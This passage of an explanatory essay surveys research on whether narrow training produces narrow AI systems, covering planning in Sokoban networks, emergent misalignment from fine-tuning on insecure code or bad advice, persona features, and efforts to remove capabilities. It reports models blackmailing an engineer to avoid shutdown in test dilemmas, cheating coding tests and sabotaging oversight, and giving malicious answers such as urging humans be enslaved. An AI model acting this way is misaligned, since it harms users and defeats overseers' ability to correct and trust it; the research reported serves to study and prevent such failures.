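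*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the planning method in another network of the same type. The network stores its plan in sets of internal numbers called channels, most of which stand for a direction of movement. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so an alternative can take over. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

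Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the Sokoban network is a learned optimizer. They distinguish it from models that fit a regression to examples in their input, because searching over data in the input is different from pursuing goals in the world. The network's world is only a small grid, but its learned objective already differs from the training objective. The reward penalizes every step, while the values in the plan don't depend on a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. They consider the mismatch harmless, but it is the same kind as in a maze program that learns to look for red things instead of doors.

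Sokoban is narrow in three of the usual senses. The input is a small grid, each output is a move in one of a few directions, and a single rule determines the score. But the standard training set contains 900,000 puzzles, according to *Looped Actor* (2026), and a sequence of moves that solves one puzzle won't solve most of the others. A system that didn't plan would need a very large number of policies, so the toy model would predict a learned optimizer.

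The experiments are consistent with that prediction but don't really test it. A proper test would train similar networks on fewer and fewer puzzles to see whether planning disappears. Bush and colleagues studied a network trained on the full set, and left how the environment and the network's design affect planning to future work. They did find evidence of planning in a network that wasn't recurrent, so recurrence isn't essential. The regression experiments did vary the number of training tasks, but their models could use a formula instead of searching.

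### How easily training can find a search

The toy model also assumes that training will find a search procedure whenever one is worthwhile. But gradient descent improves a model in small steps, and half a search procedure may not help at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Suppose that in the earlier illustration any search at all requires an extra 2,000 bits. Training then does better without search until there are about 90 instances. With a fixed requirement like this, restricting a task could prevent search altogether instead of only reducing it.

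Some recent experiments suggest that the hurdle is real. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested whether transformers could learn to find paths through a graph (a network of connected points) in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. A small transformer trained only on whether its answers were right discovered strategies for looking at most three steps ahead. Extra layers did not help, and large language models also reached a limit.

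But the same study notes that small transformers can learn to look much further ahead when their training includes both shallow and deep problems, because they can build up the strategy step by step. Easy instances can therefore make search easier to learn, just as easy subtasks helped the networks that Michaud and colleagues trained. This effect differs from the one in the toy model, where variety makes search more worthwhile. A developer who restricts a task to hard problems of one kind may make the model less likely to learn search, but the model might then learn nothing useful.

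Explicit examples of searching can also make search easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training on suitable examples with written-out reasoning can produce depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up to try another. With k layers, the transformer can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so each additional layer nearly doubles the distance, from five steps with five layers to 33 with eight. A language model that learns from written reasoning gets many such examples, whatever job its developers later give it.

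A developer who restricts a task to prevent search would want to check whether the restriction worked, and AI can now do part of the checking. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans. Without web access, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings that Bush and colleagues had made. They were better at finding out what the network represented than at using those representations to change its behaviour, and they missed that it plans from both ends. Bush and colleagues had started with a guess about what a plan would look like inside the network, which is fairly easy to make for boxes on a grid but much harder for a translation system.

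## Does training on a narrow task produce a narrow system?

Most specialized models are now general models that have been fine-tuned, so the narrow task is only the last and smallest part of their training. A safety argument based on that task holds only if fine-tuning makes the whole model narrow, or at least changes nothing outside the task. An experiment with insecure code gave strong reasons to doubt that it does either.

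### Six thousand insecure programs

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how, in early 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code that hackers could exploit. Each of the 6,000 examples in their data set paired a request, such as to write a function that copies a file, with a program that had a security hole. Nothing in the data mentioned that the code was insecure. The main model was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

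The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended. But when Betley and colleagues asked it for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans, and when they complained about a husband, it suggested poisoning him with antifreeze. On eight questions the researchers had selected, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or harmful. On a set of 48 questions, about 6% were. Before the fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment" and also found it in some open models and, at lower rates, in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini showed it only when they asked for answers in the form of code.

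In the most important control, Betley and colleagues kept nearly the same vulnerable code but changed the request to say it was for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). They also compared the insecure-code models with "jailbroken" ones, which had been fine-tuned not to refuse dangerous requests. The insecure-code models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often, yet GPT-4o trained on insecure code still refused to give a recipe for napalm. So the insecure-code training had done something other than switch off the model's refusals. Their study later appeared in *Nature* with further checks, and Paul Röttger of Oxford called its method sound in the Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*.

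The training task was narrow in subject, output format and objective, because every request was for code, every answer was a program, and one rule scored them all. Whether it was also narrow in the variety of solutions it demanded depends on whether one counts methods the model already had. Writing 6,000 different programs takes many methods, but GPT-4o knew them before fine-tuning, so the training only had to teach it to leave security holes in its code.

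In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and a matching set of secure programs. They asked each model the original eight questions 30 times and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
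| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code did far more damage than training on secure code in every model. But secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 11 and 5 points, so even harmless training on one subject can affect answers about others.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice causes broad misalignment at least as effectively as fine-tuning it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones didn't. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model's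 first suggestion for making money quickly was to rob a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts.

These percentages are hard to compare across studies. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that making the test prompts longer substantially changed the measured rate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

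### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Like a set of mazes with red doors, the 6,000 programs fit more than one lesson, including "leave holes in code" and "harm whoever is asking." Costa and Vicente cite studies of models' internals which suggest that training can produce broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one subject. This may be surprising, since the broader lesson seems to go well beyond the evidence.

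One reason may be that the model already contains most of what the broad change requires. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. From 2.1 million features, they picked ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of these, called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features. The best matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

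If such a feature exists, fine-tuning can make the model write insecure code by strengthening that feature in every context. To keep the change within coding, the model would have to learn when to use the feature, and learning that wouldn't improve its performance on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could cause broad misalignment too, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

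Nadaf contrasts two explanations for the breadth. In the "inference" account, the model treats its training data as evidence about the author. Someone who competently writes programs with hidden vulnerabilities is probably malicious, and a malicious author would give bad answers on other subjects too. In the "accumulation" account, breadth is a side effect, because some of the weights that training changes to fit the code also affect unrelated behaviour.

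Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, with the speaker introduced once as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal numbers differed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences lay largely along the same few directions in four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects increased broad misalignment, as one would expect if examples from several subjects are better evidence of a bad author.

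But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf could not keep that behaviour without the broader misbehaviour. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying the learning schedule. They found no convincing runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere.

Nadaf's evidence for the inference account is mixed and comes from a single model. When Nadaf fine-tuned that model on the original code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the insecure version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the version for a security course. Betley and colleagues found the reverse. The expected difference appeared only in a measurement of the first training step, where it was small.

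### When training stays narrow

Companies that want to improve a model's behaviour often have the opposite problem, because good behaviour learned in one setting doesn't spread to others. Anthropic encountered this problem in tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, where it could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers tried to correct such behaviour by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well.

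This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

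Training on material quite unlike the test generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when they left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories described ordinary conversations.

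This difficulty remained at the end of 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The effects of training directly against a failure aren't always narrow, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have ruled out methods that worked on only one.

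Bad behaviour can also spread only partly beyond the training task. Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks where it learned to cheat the tests. It became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage attempts to oversee it, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

### What decides how far a lesson spreads

Part of the contrast comes from the standard people apply. On the 48 questions, about 6% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. People call this change broad because the rate used to be almost zero and ought to stay there. If a company trained a model to be kinder in one setting and only 6% of its answers elsewhere became kinder, the company would call the result narrow. Good behaviour can also spread from a small data set. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

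How far the effects of training spread also seems to depend on what the training changes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which also influences every other role it plays. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect the other roles too, while training that changes only a particular role should stay with that role.

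They taught two models four habits, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests, under 15 different system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation. This gave 120 fine-tuned models. They measured the narrowness of each result as

Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

where B is how strongly the model shows the habit under a prompt. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the training prompt and in 30% under the others, Δ is 60 points. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The further a prompt had moved the model's internal state from the default before training, the narrower the result tended to be, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

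Zhao and colleagues then trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, before teaching it the habits. The narrowness of cheating fell from 18.5 points to about zero, and that of flattery fell from 26 to 5.6. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default persona does not fully explain the narrowness.

This account may help explain Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude read the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and partly stopped acting as Claude. It misbehaved even more when the AI in the story had another name. Training on such stories might mainly improve how the character in the story behaves, while advice in an ordinary conversation comes from the default assistant. But Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, not the subject, so their results don't directly show why training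 on code would affect an answer about marriage.

The reasons behind an action also seem to matter. Training on vulnerable code caused less misalignment outside coding when the request gave an innocent purpose for the code, and models learned more from examples of good conduct in a dilemma when the assistant explained its conduct. In both cases, the examples showed similar actions but gave different evidence about the assistant.

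Developers can also influence the spread through the training method. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how training a model to give unsafe medical advice leads it to give unsafe advice on home repairs. It places both rates of unsafe answers on a probit scale, where a rise from 50% to 84% is one unit, as is a rise from 84% to about 98%. On that scale, the two rates rise together in a nearly straight line. The line's slope was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers of the network and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, and 10% of repair answers were unsafe to begin with, the repair rate would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. In some cases, training the last layers taught the medical behaviour without any unsafe transfer.

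Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate.

### Removing what a model can do

Confining a habit to its context does not make a model narrow, because the model keeps all its other abilities. Costa and Vicente tested their four models on questions from 57 school and university subjects and detected no loss of accuracy after training on insecure code. A developer who wants a narrow system has to prevent it from learning other abilities or remove them afterward.

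Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the gain over Kimi K3, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

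Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts came too late to affect what the base had learned. Hacking is also hard to separate from ordinary programming, because finding a fault to repair it is much of the work needed to exploit it.

Anthropic has also tried to hold back particular skills. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes an announcement that the company limited Claude Fable 5.2's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 in general, but the two perform about equally well at tasks such as improving the design of language models. This aim is much more modest than building a narrow system, because Opus 5.5 is itself a strong general model.

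Filtering data before training has produced a cleaner result. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data from which developers had removed text on dual-use biology, which could help people make weapons as well as medicines. The models did poorly on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. This resistance matters for open models because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

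The filtered models remained general, with a gap in one area. Filtering probably works better for removing specialized facts than for removing skills that develop from many harmless skills. A filtered model might still use dangerous facts that someone puts in its input, because in-context learning doesn't require the model to have stored them.

A developer could instead try to cut unwanted skills out of a finished model. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two groups of subtasks and then pruned them, removing the neurons that contributed least to the group they wanted to keep. After they pruned as far as they could, a little retraining often brought back some of the unwanted skill. The network's random starting values affected how entangled the skills were.

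Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons when they first trained the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. This also made the unwanted skill much harder to recover. In tentative results on handwritten digits and language models, pruning a large network worked better than training a small one from scratch or teaching it to imitate the large one. The best way to make a small, specialised network may therefore sometimes be to start with a more general one.

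Developers could also decide in advance where a model will store a skill. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study summarized on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a way to keep dual-use knowledge in separate modules that can be switched on or off. The complete model is as broad as any other, but its operators could give most users a version without those modules.

### Models that start narrow

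A developer therefore can't infer much about a general model's breadth from the fact that its last training task was narrow. The model's abilities come mostly from earlier training, and fine-tuning on one subject may change its behaviour in many others or in hardly any. To predict how far the change will spread, the developer needs to know the new task, what the model had already learned, and how the new examples relate to that earlier learning.

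Models trained on a narrow task from the start, by contrast, have no earlier abilities to keep. AlphaZero's Go network never learned chess or English. Training such a network on bad moves would make it play badly, but it would have no opinions on other subjects for the training to change. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may also have fewer dangerous capabilities, be easier to understand and verify, and be less likely to escape human control, since acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills.

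Training on a narrow task limits the subjects a model knows, but not its internal mechanisms. The Sokoban networks learned to plan although they had seen only box-pushing puzzles. Narrow training also doesn't always succeed. Michaud and colleagues found that none of their 40 networks could learn the hardest subtask when trained on it alone.

Most of this evidence comes from games, tables of numbers and artificial puzzles. It is less informative about work that people describe in words, for which narrow datasets are hard to assemble. Even a dataset of only computer programs would include comments in English, error messages in many languages and accounting software containing several countries' tax rules.
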